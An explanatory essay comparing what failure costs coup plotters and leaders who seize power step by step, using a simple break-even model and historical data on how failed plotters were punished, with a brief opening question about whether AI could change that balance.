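# What failure costs coup plotters and incremental power-seekers, and whether AI changes the balance

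## Coups, step-by-step power grabs and what it means for each to fail

People try to gain political power outside the ordinary rules in two broad ways. A small group, usually of soldiers or officials, may try to remove a leader in a single illegal act. Or someone who already holds office may gather more power through a series of limited changes, such as a law that reshapes the courts or an amendment that loosens a term limit. Both can fail, but the consequences for those who attempt them appear to differ, which may help explain why people choose one over the other.

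On 19 May 2024 about 50 armed men attacked the Kinshasa home of Vital Kamerhe, a senior politician in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They also entered the Palais de la Nation, where President Félix Tshisekedi has his office, but he was not there. Their leader, Christian Malanga, a former army captain who had been living in the United States, streamed the attack live on Facebook. Security forces stopped the attack the same morning and shot Malanga dead. Associated Press (2024) reported that the army counted six dead, including Malanga and three of his men. Four months later a military court sentenced 37 people to death over the attack, according to International IDEA's *Several killed and dozens arrested in alleged coup attempt* (2024).

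Álvaro Uribe, who became president of Colombia in 2002, wanted to stay in office longer than the constitution allowed. Congress passed a law for a referendum on whether he could run for a third consecutive term. On 26 February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the law by seven votes to two, and its ruling could not be appealed, as Associated Press' *Colombia court blocks Uribe from seeking 3rd term* reported. The judges found, among other things, that the referendum campaign had raised 30 times the legal limit. Uribe immediately said he respected the ruling, according to Colombia Reports' *Re-election referendum entirely unconstitutional*, and he served out his term. *A Key Decision in Colombia* (Botero, 2010) stressed that the outcome had seemed far from obvious beforehand.

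### Coups and plots

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an "illegal and overt" effort by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to remove the leader in power, and much of the later work on coups starts from this definition. The target must be the chief executive, so Powell and Thyne leave out the South Vietnamese officers who dissolved the legislature and arrested political leaders in December 1964 but did not try to remove the president. The people behind the attempt must come from inside the state, which rules out the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. They need not be soldiers, and the attempt need not be violent.

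These choices affect any statistics on failure. When Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier sources, about 64 percent did not fit their definition. Of these, 167 involved no open challenge to the leader, 153 were insurgent fighting, and 52 were power grabs by the leader.

Malanga's attack is hard to classify. He had left the army and lived abroad, so it meets the definition only if people inside the Congolese state took part. Under the coding appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, an attack led by someone who had already broken with the regime counts as a coup attempt if serving soldiers helped plan and carry it out, but not if soldiers joined only after it began. Malanga's target is also unclear. Kamerhe's camp described an assassination attempt, not a coup, according to eNCA's *Foiled coup risks inflaming DR Congo tensions, experts warn*. But the Congolese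 army called it a coup attempt, and the state's view matters more than a researcher's coding rule when assessing the consequences of failure, because the state does the punishing.

A plot is a coup that nobody has launched. (A plotter is anyone who plans or takes part in a coup, launched or not.) Powell and Thyne leave plots out of their data because news outlets often miss them and governments have reason to invent them as grounds for repression. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and it is impossible to know whether they would have acted. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, in its appendix, counts a plot as an attempt once troops or weapons visibly move or the plotters publicly announce that the leader is out.

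Brazil is hard to place on either side of that line. The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, first recorded a December 2022 event there as an attempted coup and later reclassified it as a conspiracy. Even so, in September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison on charges that arose from a plot to overturn his 2022 election defeat, according to *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account* (2025), a Talking Points Memo piece by scholars of coups.

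### Power grabs by people already in office

In a self-coup, the sitting leader attacks the other institutions of the state. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) describes self-coups as rapid moves by which leaders "overthrow" their own governments and illegitimately keep or extend their power. In the best-known example, from 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. Goldsmith lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus another 90 borderline incidents that did not fully meet the criteria.

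The storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is a borderline case. Supporters of President Donald Trump broke in to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues point out in *A Coup at the Capitol?* (2022) that standard definitions of a coup require an attempt against the leader in power, but this attempt was meant to keep him there. "Self-coup" fits better, although the crowd came from outside the state.

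A term extension is a leader's attempt to stay in office past the limit that applied when they took office. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, calls these attempts "autocoups" and finds 83 of them between 1945 and 2023. In 37 cases the leader tried to change the rules to allow re-election. Other leaders delayed or cancelled elections, or declared themselves president for life. Zhu includes moves that are legal in form but defeat the purpose of the limit, so some cases are awkward to classify. Vladimir Putin left the Russian presidency on schedule in 2008 and became prime minister under Dmitry Medvedev. He broke no term limit, but Zhu treats this as a term extension because Putin remained the country's effective leader.

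Executive aggrandizement need not involve a term limit. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term for elected leaders who "weaken checks on executive power one by one", through votes or lawful decrees and more slowly than a coup would. Its main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges, and a 2014 law increased the justice minister's control over the judiciary. More than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months of that law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees clear signs of executive aggrandizement in the United States under Trump's second presidency.

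Aggrandizement can come close to a self-coup, as it did in Ecuador. In 2007 President Rafael Correa won 82 percent support for a constitutional assembly in a referendum, then persuaded that assembly to force Congress into permanent recess and take over its work. The result was similar to Fujimori's closing of a congress by decree, but Correa achieved it through an elected body, and Bermeo counts it as aggrandizement.

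Autocrats also build up power piece by piece. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) note in *Incumbent takeovers* that researchers call this "personalization", among other names. "Incremental power-seeking" is a convenient name for all efforts to gain power through a series of limited steps, often lawful in form, none of which ends the existing order by itself.

These forms overlap, and one leader can use several of them. After his self-coup, Fujimori obtained a new constitution in 1993 that let him run again, and Zhu dates his term extension to that year. François Duvalier of Haiti began with a smaller step, a 1961 amendment that allowed his immediate re-election, and made himself president for life in 1964. Cancelling an election is as abrupt as closing a parliament, while some self-coups follow years of small steps. In the forum on the Capitol attack, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba suggest sorting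 such events by whether they remove a leader or keep one in place, and by whether the means are constitutional. The consequences of failure probably depend as much on pace as on either of these, because a slow move leaves more room for retreat.

### When has an attempt failed?

A coup fails when the leader stays in power. Some coups remove the leader only briefly, so Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed by that rule. A plot fails when the authorities uncover it or the plotters give up. A self-coup fails when the institutions under attack survive and the leader has to back down.

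Zhu divides leaders who fail to extend their terms into those who lose office and those who complete their original term, as Uribe did. This difference matters a lot to the leader, but a simple count of failures would hide it.

In incremental power-seeking, a single step fails when someone blocks it or the power-seeker withdraws it, and the whole campaign fails when the power-seeker loses office or others undo the gains. Bermeo argues that power can be "clawed back" as long as some electoral competition continues, and she cites the Venezuelan opposition's capture of the national legislature in 2015. The government later stripped that legislature of most of its power, so it can be hard to tell when a campaign has failed for good. Losing office is also an imperfect test of failure, because a leader who leaves on the scheduled date may have lost nothing that he would otherwise have kept.

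### Comparing like with like

Malanga risked everything in a single morning, whereas Uribe's referendum was a later step in a longer effort. Uribe's allies in Congress had already changed the rules once, which allowed his re-election in 2006, and the court left that gain in place when it blocked the referendum. Comparing the two cases therefore sets a whole attempt against part of one, so it doesn't show that incremental power-seeking is almost free of risk.

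Small risks also accumulate over a long campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 5 percent chance of provoking a reaction that drives the leader from office. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such reaction over ten steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The risk in real campaigns will differ, because leaders can stop when they sense danger, and early successes may weaken the people who would resist later steps. Later steps are also often bolder, which can raise the risk.

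The success rate therefore depends on whether we count steps or leaders. Baturo and Tolstrup record 495 takeover events by 279 leaders. A leader who completed four steps and fell because of the fifth would have an 80 percent success rate if we count steps, but would be a failure if we count leaders.

Some real leaders' careers are just as hard to classify. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras tried to amend the constitution to permit future re-election, and the army removed him in a coup, so one failed step ended his campaign. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele brought armed soldiers into the legislature in February 2020, threatened to dissolve it and then backed down. On its own, that was a failed self-coup, but his party won a legislative supermajority the following year and has since lifted presidential term limits, so it looks more like a setback in a successful campaign.

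It is therefore fairer to compare a failed coup with a failed campaign than with a single blocked step. The counterpart of a blocked step, if it has one, is an early move in a plot that comes to nothing, such as sounding out a fellow officer, though even that can be fatal. In 1978 the Zairean dictator Mobutu Sese Seko executed more than a dozen junior officers and civilians over an alleged plot, according to Talking Points Memo. But plots that people quietly abandon leave little trace, as do draft laws that leaders quietly shelve, so the records of both coups and incremental power grabs lean towards attempts that went far enough to attract notice.

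### Four kinds of loss

The cost of failure is what a person loses from a failed attempt, compared with their position before acting. The loss can be personal, such as death, prison or exile, or professional, as when a parliament impeaches a president or a government dismisses an officer.

Followers and family may suffer as well. In the Malanga case, Human Rights Watch (2024) said at least two of the attackers may have died while trying to escape custody, and called for an impartial investigation of alleged summary executions. Three Americans among those sentenced to death had their sentences reduced to life imprisonment in April 2025 and went to US prisons to serve them.

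The last possible loss is the cause, meaning whatever the person wanted power for. A cause can survive even when its leader is severely punished. Hugo Chávez went to prison for leading a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, then won the 1998 presidential election. These losses are worth separating because counting only deaths and prison terms would understate how much a leader loses when a failed campaign leaves them free but years of their work are reversed.

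The idea that the consequences of failure steer people away from coups and towards small steps rests on several claims, any of which could be wrong on its own. The first two are that failed coups bring severe punishment and that failed small steps do little harm to those who take them. The third is that this difference affects which strategy people choose, though they might prefer small steps for other reasons. The newest claim is that AI could offset the difference by doing work that once required many human supporters, which would make a sudden attempt more likely to succeed.

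## How the cost of failure enters the decision to act

A person deciding whether to seize power has to weigh the possible gains from success and costs of failure against doing nothing. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt's *When to Expect a Coup D’État?* (2016) applies this reasoning to coups, drawing on Gary Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime. In this account, plotters act when the payoffs from success and failure, each weighted by its probability, add up to more than the status quo offers. Rearranging this condition gives the lowest chance of success that a plotter should accept.

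### The break-even chance

V is the value of winning, C is the loss from failing, p is the chance of success, and S is the baseline, or what the person can expect without making an attempt. V, C and S are measured from the person's present position, which counts as zero, so S is positive for an officer who expects a promotion and negative for one who expects to lose his post.

The attempt brings V with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so it pays when

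pV − (1 − p)C > S

Expanding the brackets and collecting the terms in p gives p(V + C) > S + C. Dividing by V + C then gives the break-even chance, p*:

p* = (S + C) / (V + C)

The table applies the formula to four imaginary plotters. All the payoffs and step-by-step odds here and below are illustrations, in arbitrary units.

| Value of winning (V) | Baseline (S) | Loss from failing (C) | Break-even chance (p*) |
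|--|--|--|--|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 100 | 20 | 300 | 80% |
| 100 | −50 | 100 | 25% |

A penalty as large as the prize raises the break-even chance of success from 20 to 60 percent. Tripling that penalty adds another 20 points, because C appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Harsher punishment always raises the chance of success a plotter needs, but each equal increase in the penalty raises it by less than the one before.

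What a plotter expects if he does nothing can matter as much as the penalty for failure. The last plotter faces the same penalty as the second but expects ruin even if he does not act, perhaps because a purge is coming, so he needs only a 25 percent chance of success to justify a coup. His real chance may be poor, though, because dictators tend to purge elites when they are temporarily less able to mount a coup, according to Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*.

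### What chance do real plotters accept?

Nobody can observe V, C or S directly. Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, therefore leaves out the baseline and treats the prize and the penalty as roughly equal, since both are huge and hard to measure. The break-even chance of success is then 50 percent. In Powell and Thyne's data, Qi counts 245 successes in 491 coup attempts, or 49.9 percent.

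The match depends on a baseline of zero, which makes it less impressive. The second plotter in the table also has a prize equal to the penalty, but he needs a 60 percent chance of success because he has something to lose by acting.

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) still gives a reason to take the success rate seriously. In this model, plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the share of coups that succeed reflects the plotters' own balance of risk and reward. That would explain why the share has stayed near one-half while coup attempts have become much rarer.

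Even if this is right, we can't infer how severe the penalty is from the success rate alone. We would also need to know what plotters expected to happen if they did nothing, and they rarely leave a reliable record of that. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100. A plotter who expects 20 from doing nothing and faces a penalty of 60 breaks even at a 50 percent chance of success, but so does one who expects −50 from doing nothing and faces a penalty of 200.

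The success rate also depends on what researchers count. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use the Cline Center's data for 1950 to 2021 and find 839 country-years with a coup, of which 376, or about 45 percent, had a successful one. But the failures include 198 cases labeled as conspiracies, a term that also covers plots nobody launched. If none of the 198 was launched, the success rate for launched coups would be about 59 percent.

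### Small steps and second tries

Now suppose a president proposes a law that would weaken the courts. The president gains 20 if the law passes and loses 2 in prestige if someone blocks it. The president keeps the office and its benefits either way, so the baseline is zero. The proposal breaks even when the law's chance of passing is 2 / (20 + 2), or about 9 percent.

Formal models of backsliding often make a similar assumption. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews these models and builds a general version. An incumbent proposes a reform, and a "restrainer", such as a court or the opposition, can oppose it at a cost to itself. If the restrainer succeeds, the old limits stay in force, and the incumbent makes policy within them and faces the voters. The incumbent faces no separate penalty for having tried. The model assumes this, so it isn't evidence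 that real leaders face no such penalty.

A campaign of five steps worth 20 each is worth as much in total as the coup. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success and the campaign ends the first time a step is blocked, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, well below the 60 percent that the second plotter in the table would need.

If the president can attempt each step twice, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The chance of completing all five steps then rises from 33 percent (0.8⁵) to 82 percent (0.96⁵).

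We can also ask what the campaign is worth on average, if the president keeps the gains from completed steps and loses 2 at each block:

| What happens after a block | Chance of completing all five steps | Average value |
|--|--|--|
| The campaign ends and earlier gains are lost | 33% | 31 |
| The campaign ends but earlier gains remain | 33% | 52 |
| One more try at each step, and earlier gains remain | 82% | 86 |

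Being able to stop and keep earlier gains adds 21 units here, and the second try adds another 34. Removing the penalty for blocked steps entirely would add only about 2 units to the last figure. A low cost of failure therefore matters to someone working in small steps mainly because it leaves them free and in office, able to try again or stop.

The direct penalty also matters a great deal to a plotter. Suppose a coup also has five stages, each with an 80 percent chance of success, but all must succeed and failure at any stage carries a penalty of 100. The coup's average value is about −34.

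The option to stop is especially useful to someone who doesn't know how strong the opposition is. Suppose opponents are equally likely to always give way or always block. Someone who attempts a single coup, gaining 100 if it succeeds and losing 100 if it fails, breaks even on average. Someone who takes small steps learns from the first one whether opponents will block, and either loses 2 and stops or carries on and gains 100, for an average gain of 49.

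Economists have studied a similar choice in the transition from communism. Dewatripont and Roland used a model in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995) to show that gradual reforms may be easier to start than a "big bang". They also concluded that governments should order reforms so that the early ones create supporters for the later ones. If power-seekers can do the same, one step changes the odds of the next, an effect the calculation above does not include.

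### When one step affects the next

The calculations so far rest on five assumptions:

- Steps succeed or fail independently of each other.
- The cost of failure stays the same.
- The person knows the odds.
- One person makes the decision.
- That person is neutral towards risk, so a sure gain of 10 is as good as an even chance of 20.

Independence matters most for the retry calculation. Suppose all five steps depend on the same court majority, which has an 80 percent chance of being friendly. The chance of completing all five is then 80 percent even without retries, because a court that allows one step will allow them all. But a second try doesn't help, because a hostile court will block the step again. So assuming independence can make a campaign without retries look too hard and retries look too useful.

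Opponents may also learn from a failed step and be better prepared for a retry. If this lowers the chance of success on a retry from 80 to 50 percent, the chance of completing the campaign falls from 82 to 59 percent. If retries succeed only 20 percent of the time, the campaign succeeds 42 percent of the time, not much better than with no retries.

In a 2023 model by Howell and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues review, an incumbent whose reform is blocked can't propose any more but keeps the authority gained from earlier reforms, as in the middle row of the second table. The restrainer may still accept reforms because it might want the incumbent to have the extra power in a future emergency, and each reform it accepts makes a further expansion possible.

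Voters can learn about the leader's aims, too. In a 2021 model by Chiopris and colleagues, also in the review, voters can't tell whether a leader wants an extreme policy or is a "closet autocrat" who wants power for its own sake. They tolerate institutional reform up to a limit, which is lower when they think autocrats are more common. By this logic, a bold step that fails and exposes the leader's aims would lower the limit for the next step.

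But opponents don't always learn. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman draw on sixteen cases to argue that incremental abuses of power divide and disorient the opposition. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) start from the puzzle of how small steps can add up to a catastrophe because the people they harm don't react in time.

In a later version of the Luo and Przeworski model, each successful step raises the leader's chance of staying in office without the voters' support, so early success makes later success more likely. A popular leader can keep going because voters prefer him to the likely alternatives. An unpopular leader also keeps going, even though he expects voters to punish him, because manipulation is his only hope of staying in office. His position resembles that of the plotter with a baseline of −50.

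Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 possible causes of coups in more than three million regressions and found that previous coups were among the most robust predictors. They suggest that a recent coup shows other would-be plotters that people can coordinate against a leader. Someone other than the person who took the risk may therefore benefit from the lesson, whereas a president who withdraws a bill can use what he learned himself.

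### When the cost of failure changes

A blocked step may occasionally lead to disaster. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who can gain power at the expense of his allies, who may try to deter him by threatening a coup. Suppose a blocked step usually brings a loss of 2 but has a one-in-ten chance of provoking an overthrow, which brings a loss of 100. The average loss from a blocked step is then 11.8, and the chance of success needed to break even rises from 9 to 37 percent.

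A step with an 80 percent chance of success would still be worth taking unless the average loss from being blocked reached 80, four times the gain from success. Leaders who have more to lose by leaving office as they gather power may move towards that point, so assuming a constant loss from failure probably makes the later steps look safer than they are.

A leader can also gain from a step that is blocked or abandoned. In a 2023 model by Grillo and Prato, voters judge a leader partly against what they feared he would do. A leader who weakens democratic limits and then holds back from an extreme policy can gain support because voters are relieved. Taking such a step can therefore benefit a leader who never expects to use the power it offers. Grillo and colleagues note that this works less well in a highly polarized electorate, where voters care more about policy than about democracy.

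### When people misjudge the odds

Misjudging the odds is much more dangerous for a plotter than for someone taking small steps. Suppose a plotter needs a 60 percent chance of success and believes he has 65 percent, but really has 50 percent. If the prize and the penalty are both 100, his coup is worth zero on average, which is 20 less than he would have had by not acting. The same 15-point mistake will rarely change a president's decision about a step that needs only a 9 percent chance.

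Plotters who overestimate their chances are more likely to act than those who underestimate them, so coups that actually happen will include too many overconfident plotters. The observed success rate could therefore be lower than the plotters' break-even chance of success. Plotters who wait for much better odds than they need would raise the observed rate.

### When other people have to join

The formula treats a coup as one person's choice, but a plotter needs other people, and each of them makes a separate calculation. Suppose a junior officer would gain 30 from a successful coup but lose 100 if it failed. With a baseline of zero, that officer needs a 77 percent chance of success. A leader with the same baseline and penalty but a prize of 100 needs only 50 percent.

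*A Game‐Theoretic Model Of The Coup D'État* (Sutter, 2000) focuses on the leaders of groups that could intervene once a coup is under way. Baker and colleagues model many potential participants who don't know exactly how strong the regime is. Each person receives a private signal of its strength and joins if the regime looks weak enough. At the cutoff for joining, the chance of success is C / (V + C), which is the break-even formula with a baseline of zero.

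When private signals become almost exact in the model, a coup succeeds only if the share of potential participants needed to topple the regime is no more than V / (V + C), where V is the prize and C is the penalty. If the prize and the penalty are both 100, a coup can succeed when it needs no more than half of the potential participants. If the penalty rises to 300, the limit falls to a quarter. A harsher penalty thus raises the chance of success each person requires before joining, and it also lowers the actual chance, because everyone knows that the others are afraid too. If AI could replace some of the people needed, it would change this part of the calculation.

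The data are consistent with the idea that participation helps coups succeed. Baker and colleagues found that 71 of 82 coup attempts with broad popular support succeeded (87%), compared with 305 of 559 that were neither popular nor conspiratorial (55%). But people may join a coup because it already looks likely to win, so these figures don't show how much extra support improves the odds.

Capozza disagrees about the effects of both numbers and fear. In this model, arms, command and closeness to the leader decide the outcome, and extra people add nothing by themselves. The winners purge the losers, so people who might have stayed neutral hurry to join the side they expect to win. A reputation for brutality can therefore help plotters, until people fear them too much to want them in power.

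The two models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about people who stay out. Baker and colleagues assume that staying out carries no penalty, so harsh punishment for failed plotters deters people from taking part. Capozza assumes that staying out can be dangerous, which amounts to giving bystanders a negative baseline. Which model fits better probably depends on the country and on how widely the winners of past struggles have punished people who took no side.

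### When people care about risk

If V, C and S already measure how strongly a person feels about each outcome, the formula accounts for the person's attitude to risk. If they measure something else, such as money or years of freedom, the formula must be adjusted. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would treat a penalty of 100 as 200. The second plotter in the first table would then need a 73 percent chance of success instead of 60 percent. The president's small step would need 17 percent instead of 9 percent, still far below an 80 percent chance.

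Other people may enjoy the gamble, or care so much about a cause that prison matters little to them, and so would accept worse odds than the formula implies. Such people are probably more common among those who launch coups than among officers in general, because cautious officers tend not to attempt coups.

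## What happens to people who lead failed coups

People who fail in a coup may die the same day, spend decades in prison or only lose their jobs. The calculations so far treat the penalty for failure as a single number, but the average penalty depends on how often each outcome happens.

In the Colpus dataset, which begins in 1946, about half of all coup attempts failed, close to the share in Powell and Thyne's data. There have been around seven attempts a year since 1945, according to *The Morning After* on The Journal of Politics Blog, so three or four fail in a typical year. Some fail because of bad weather or a poor network connection, so failure doesn't always mean bad planning. Attempts continue, and Powell and Thyne provisionally added one in Niger on 29 August 2026. Nearly three-quarters of attempts take place in dictatorships, where a leader who survives can often choose the punishment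 freely.

### Gaps in the records

Researchers have much better records of coups than of what happened to the people who launched them. The Cline Center's dataset codes whether each event succeeded, who started it and what happened to the deposed leader. After a failed coup, the leader is usually still in office and the plotters are in danger, but the dataset does not track what happens to them.

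Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and recorded whether they were civilians or junior, mid-ranking or senior officers. Their data don't cover what happened to these people afterwards. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) combines executed plotters, executed leaders and people who died during the coup itself in a single death count. A count of 20 could therefore mean 20 deaths in the fighting or 20 officers executed afterwards.

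The best available evidence on what happens to failed coup plotters is one rough global estimate and one detailed study of seven African countries. No source gives a full worldwide breakdown of how many died in the attempt, were executed, went to prison, left the country, lost their posts or escaped punishment.

### How many plotters get off lightly?

The political scientists Chin and Wright have documented the fates of hundreds of coup leaders. In a Talking Points Memo article on Bolsonaro's conviction, they write that most leaders of failed coups survive, though security forces kill some during the attempt, as they did Malanga. They cite a global estimate that 40 percent of coup conspirators receive relatively light punishment. Many lose only their rank or office. Exile is especially common because it discourages the plotters' supporters from mobilizing.

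De Bruin and Sullivan (2025), in *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election*, report that governments imprisoned or executed slightly over 60 percent of conspirators in all failed coups between 1950 and 2010. This looks like the other half of the same estimate, and the numbers fit together well, but the link is an inference because both articles attribute their figure only to "one recent estimate".

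If the two figures do come from the same study, "light" punishment means anything short of prison or execution. That definition would group a general exiled for life with a captain who misses a promotion, and an officer jailed for six months with one who is executed. It is also unclear how the estimate classifies people who died during the attempt.

The estimate can only include identified conspirators. Good Authority's *After Guinea-Bissau's failed coup attempt, expect the government to reshuffle political elites* describes officials who opposed the ruler but took no active part in the coup as an "invisible enemy", because they can blend back into the government. For example, after insiders led by the commander of the Imperial Guards tried to overthrow Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia in 1960, the emperor knew who had launched the coup but not who had sympathized with it. If many people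 who helped plan coups also escaped notice, the true share of plotters who got off lightly was higher than 40 percent.

The share may well be lower for leaders. Suppose a plot has two leaders and 18 followers, and the government executes both leaders, jails ten followers and dismisses the other eight. Then 40 percent of the conspirators are punished lightly, but neither leader is. The estimate is therefore a better guide to the risk for an officer who joins a coup than for the person who organizes it.

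Even if coup leaders did have a 40 percent chance of light punishment, they would still need good odds of success. The plotter in the earlier table, with a prize of 100, a baseline of 20 and a penalty of 300, needs an 80 percent chance of success. If there is a 40 percent chance that his penalty for failure will be only 50, his average penalty falls to 200 and he needs a 73 percent chance of success, still far above the rate at which coups succeed.

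### Plotters in seven African countries

The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from Shen-Bayh's *Strategies of Repression* (2018), which covers 2,563 people implicated in coup plots in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia. The data run from 1957, when Ghana became independent, to 1994. Governments rarely published records of how they treated alleged conspirators, so Shen-Bayh used more than 2,000 British documents, many of them secret for decades, and about 5,000 newspaper reports. Shen-Bayh included only people mentioned in at least two sources.

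Most of these people stood trial or were detained without one. Far fewer were executed or deported. The table shows how many went to prison and how many received clemency, meaning a pardon or reduced sentence from the president.

| | Went to prison | Received clemency |
|--|--|--|
| Stood trial | 956 | 686 |
| Did not stand trial | 1,151 | 79 |

Shen-Bayh reports that more than 70 percent of those who went to court received clemency, compared with about 7 percent of those detained without trial. The four counts add up to 2,872, more than the whole sample, so some people must be counted twice. The reported percentages match the counts only if the people who received clemency are also counted as having gone to prison. In that case, about 82 percent of the people in the data went to prison at some point, but roughly a third of those prisoners later received clemency.

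The share who went to prison is well above the global estimate of 60 percent, even though that estimate also includes executions. The difference may have more to do with the sources than with Africa. Diplomatic reports and newspapers might both mention an officer who went to prison, but probably not one whose commander quietly moved him to a remote post.

Presidents who reduced plotters' sentences typically replaced execution with prison, while those who pardoned plotters released them early. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah put several senior members of his cabinet on trial over an alleged plot to kill him. He was so determined to convict them that he had the case tried twice, under different chief justices. Soon after the guilty verdicts in 1964, he reduced all the death sentences to prison terms. In Sierra Leone, the Supreme Court sentenced Brigadier David Lansana and several others to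 death in 1970 for a failed coup against President Siaka Stevens. A year later, Stevens pardoned and released six of them, including Lansana.

If clemency is common, the sentences plotters receive overstate how much they lose by failing. Suppose half of the harshly punished plotters in the earlier example are released early, which cuts their loss from 300 to 100. The average penalty falls again, from 200 to 140, and the chance of success needed to justify an attempt falls from 73 to 67 percent. But plotters can't be sure of a pardon, and a president can encourage them to believe he won't grant one.

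The data also have gaps that could make punishment look milder than it was. Shen-Bayh warns that the records probably miss many people whom governments detained in secret, and they may also miss secret killings. Coverage also depended on how much interest British officials took in each country. Some of the alleged plots may never have existed. In those cases, the data show what happened to people accused of plotting, which could also happen to an innocent official.

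### Why some plotters fare worse than others

*Trials and detention.* In most countries, we expect plotters to be safer before an independent court than before a military tribunal. Chin and Wright agree that punishment outside independent courts is often more severe, citing summary executions and death sentences from tribunals and "people's courts". But the African data suggest that even a court under the ruler's influence can be better for the accused than no court.

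Shen-Bayh argues that these trials were mainly a performance for other members of the regime. The prosecution told a simple story in which the challenger rebelled and failed, and the publicity let each official see that everyone else had heard it too. Officials who expected others to stay loyal had more reason to stay loyal themselves. Once the trial had achieved this, the president could safely spare the accused, who had learned the consequences of disloyalty and might even be useful again.

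Military courts could serve the same purpose, and in these countries they were not always separate from the civilian system. A 1962 law in Ghana required a judge advocate general, appointed by the president, to advise courts martial on the law, and allowed appeals to a court that included senior civilian judges. A plotter sent before a "military tribunal" can therefore face anything from a hearing with some legal procedure to a few minutes in front of officers who have already decided on the sentence.

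*Insiders and outsiders.* Whether plotters went to trial also depended heavily on who they were. Shen-Bayh estimates that a member of the ruling party or the armed forces had a more than 90 percent chance of being tried, compared with 18 percent for a member of the opposition. The figure was close to 100 percent for soldiers alone and about 60 percent for ruling-party politicians. Politicians who had left the ruling party for the opposition did no better than those who had always been in opposition. Shen-Bayh (2022), in *Who Goes to Trial?*, describes the same division between insiders and outsiders.

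This makes it hard to tell how much the trial itself helped. Insiders had friends in the army and the party who might have pressed for mercy even without a trial. If so, these connections could explain both why the president chose a trial and why he later granted clemency.

*Fear of a second revolt.* Killing a popular insider can create new enemies. In Kenya in 1969, a gunman killed Tom Mboya, a founding member of the ruling party and a critic of President Jomo Kenyatta. Many people believed Kenyatta had ordered the murder, and the killing deepened ethnic divisions within the party and the army. Two years later, Kenyatta accused members of his own regime of plotting a coup. Most of the accused were from ethnic groups that had recently clashed with Kenyatta and his fellow Kikuyu. He had them tried in the High Court rather than killed. The attorney general mocked their chances of success as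 "a million to one", and the accused confessed and begged for forgiveness.

Kenyatta had shown that he could detain opponents without trial, so his choice suggests he was worried about how other insiders would react. A plotter with a large following may therefore be safer than one without. But that following also makes him more dangerous to leave alive, so one government might pardon a popular plotter and another might kill him.

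Senior people have more followers and are more able to try again, so their punishment is also hard to predict. Nkrumah's ministers and Brigadier Lansana were spared, while in Zaire in 1978 Mobutu executed junior officers and civilians. These few cases can't establish that juniors usually fare worse, but they do show that the highest-ranking plotter doesn't always receive the harshest punishment.

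*Bloodshed.* A coup that kills people seems likely to bring harsher sentences, since it adds murder to the charges and gives the victims' colleagues a reason for revenge. This is hard to test with the Center for Systemic Peace's death counts because they include executions of plotters. A coup followed by many executions would look bloody even if nobody died in the attempt. A proper test would need separate counts of deaths before and after the plotters' defeat.

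Coup plotters in democracies probably face less risk of execution, because independent courts are more common there, but they can still receive long prison sentences, such as Bolsonaro's of more than 27 years. Dictators may also have more to gain from punishing plotters harshly. *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) compares how severely leaders punished failed coups with how long those leaders then stayed in office. Authoritarian leaders who carried out harsher purges lasted longer, but democratic leaders gained no advantage from purging.

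Easton and Siverson argue that harsh purges lengthen a leader's tenure by removing rivals and frightening others who might try again. But leaders who were already secure may have been able to purge more people, while weaker ones had to compromise. In that case, harsh purges would go with long tenure without causing it. Either way, dictators who look at their predecessors' records may conclude that severity is safer.

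This is consistent with the frequent clemency in the African data. A ruler can remove a large group of officers from the army, which protects him from another coup, and later release some of them from prison without ever giving them back their commands.

### Purges after the coup

Punishment often spreads beyond the plotters. *The Morning After*, by Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2022), covers more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016. According to their summary on The Journal of Politics Blog, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet in the year after a failed coup, compared with years without a coup attempt. In a cabinet of 25, that is two or three additional ministers.

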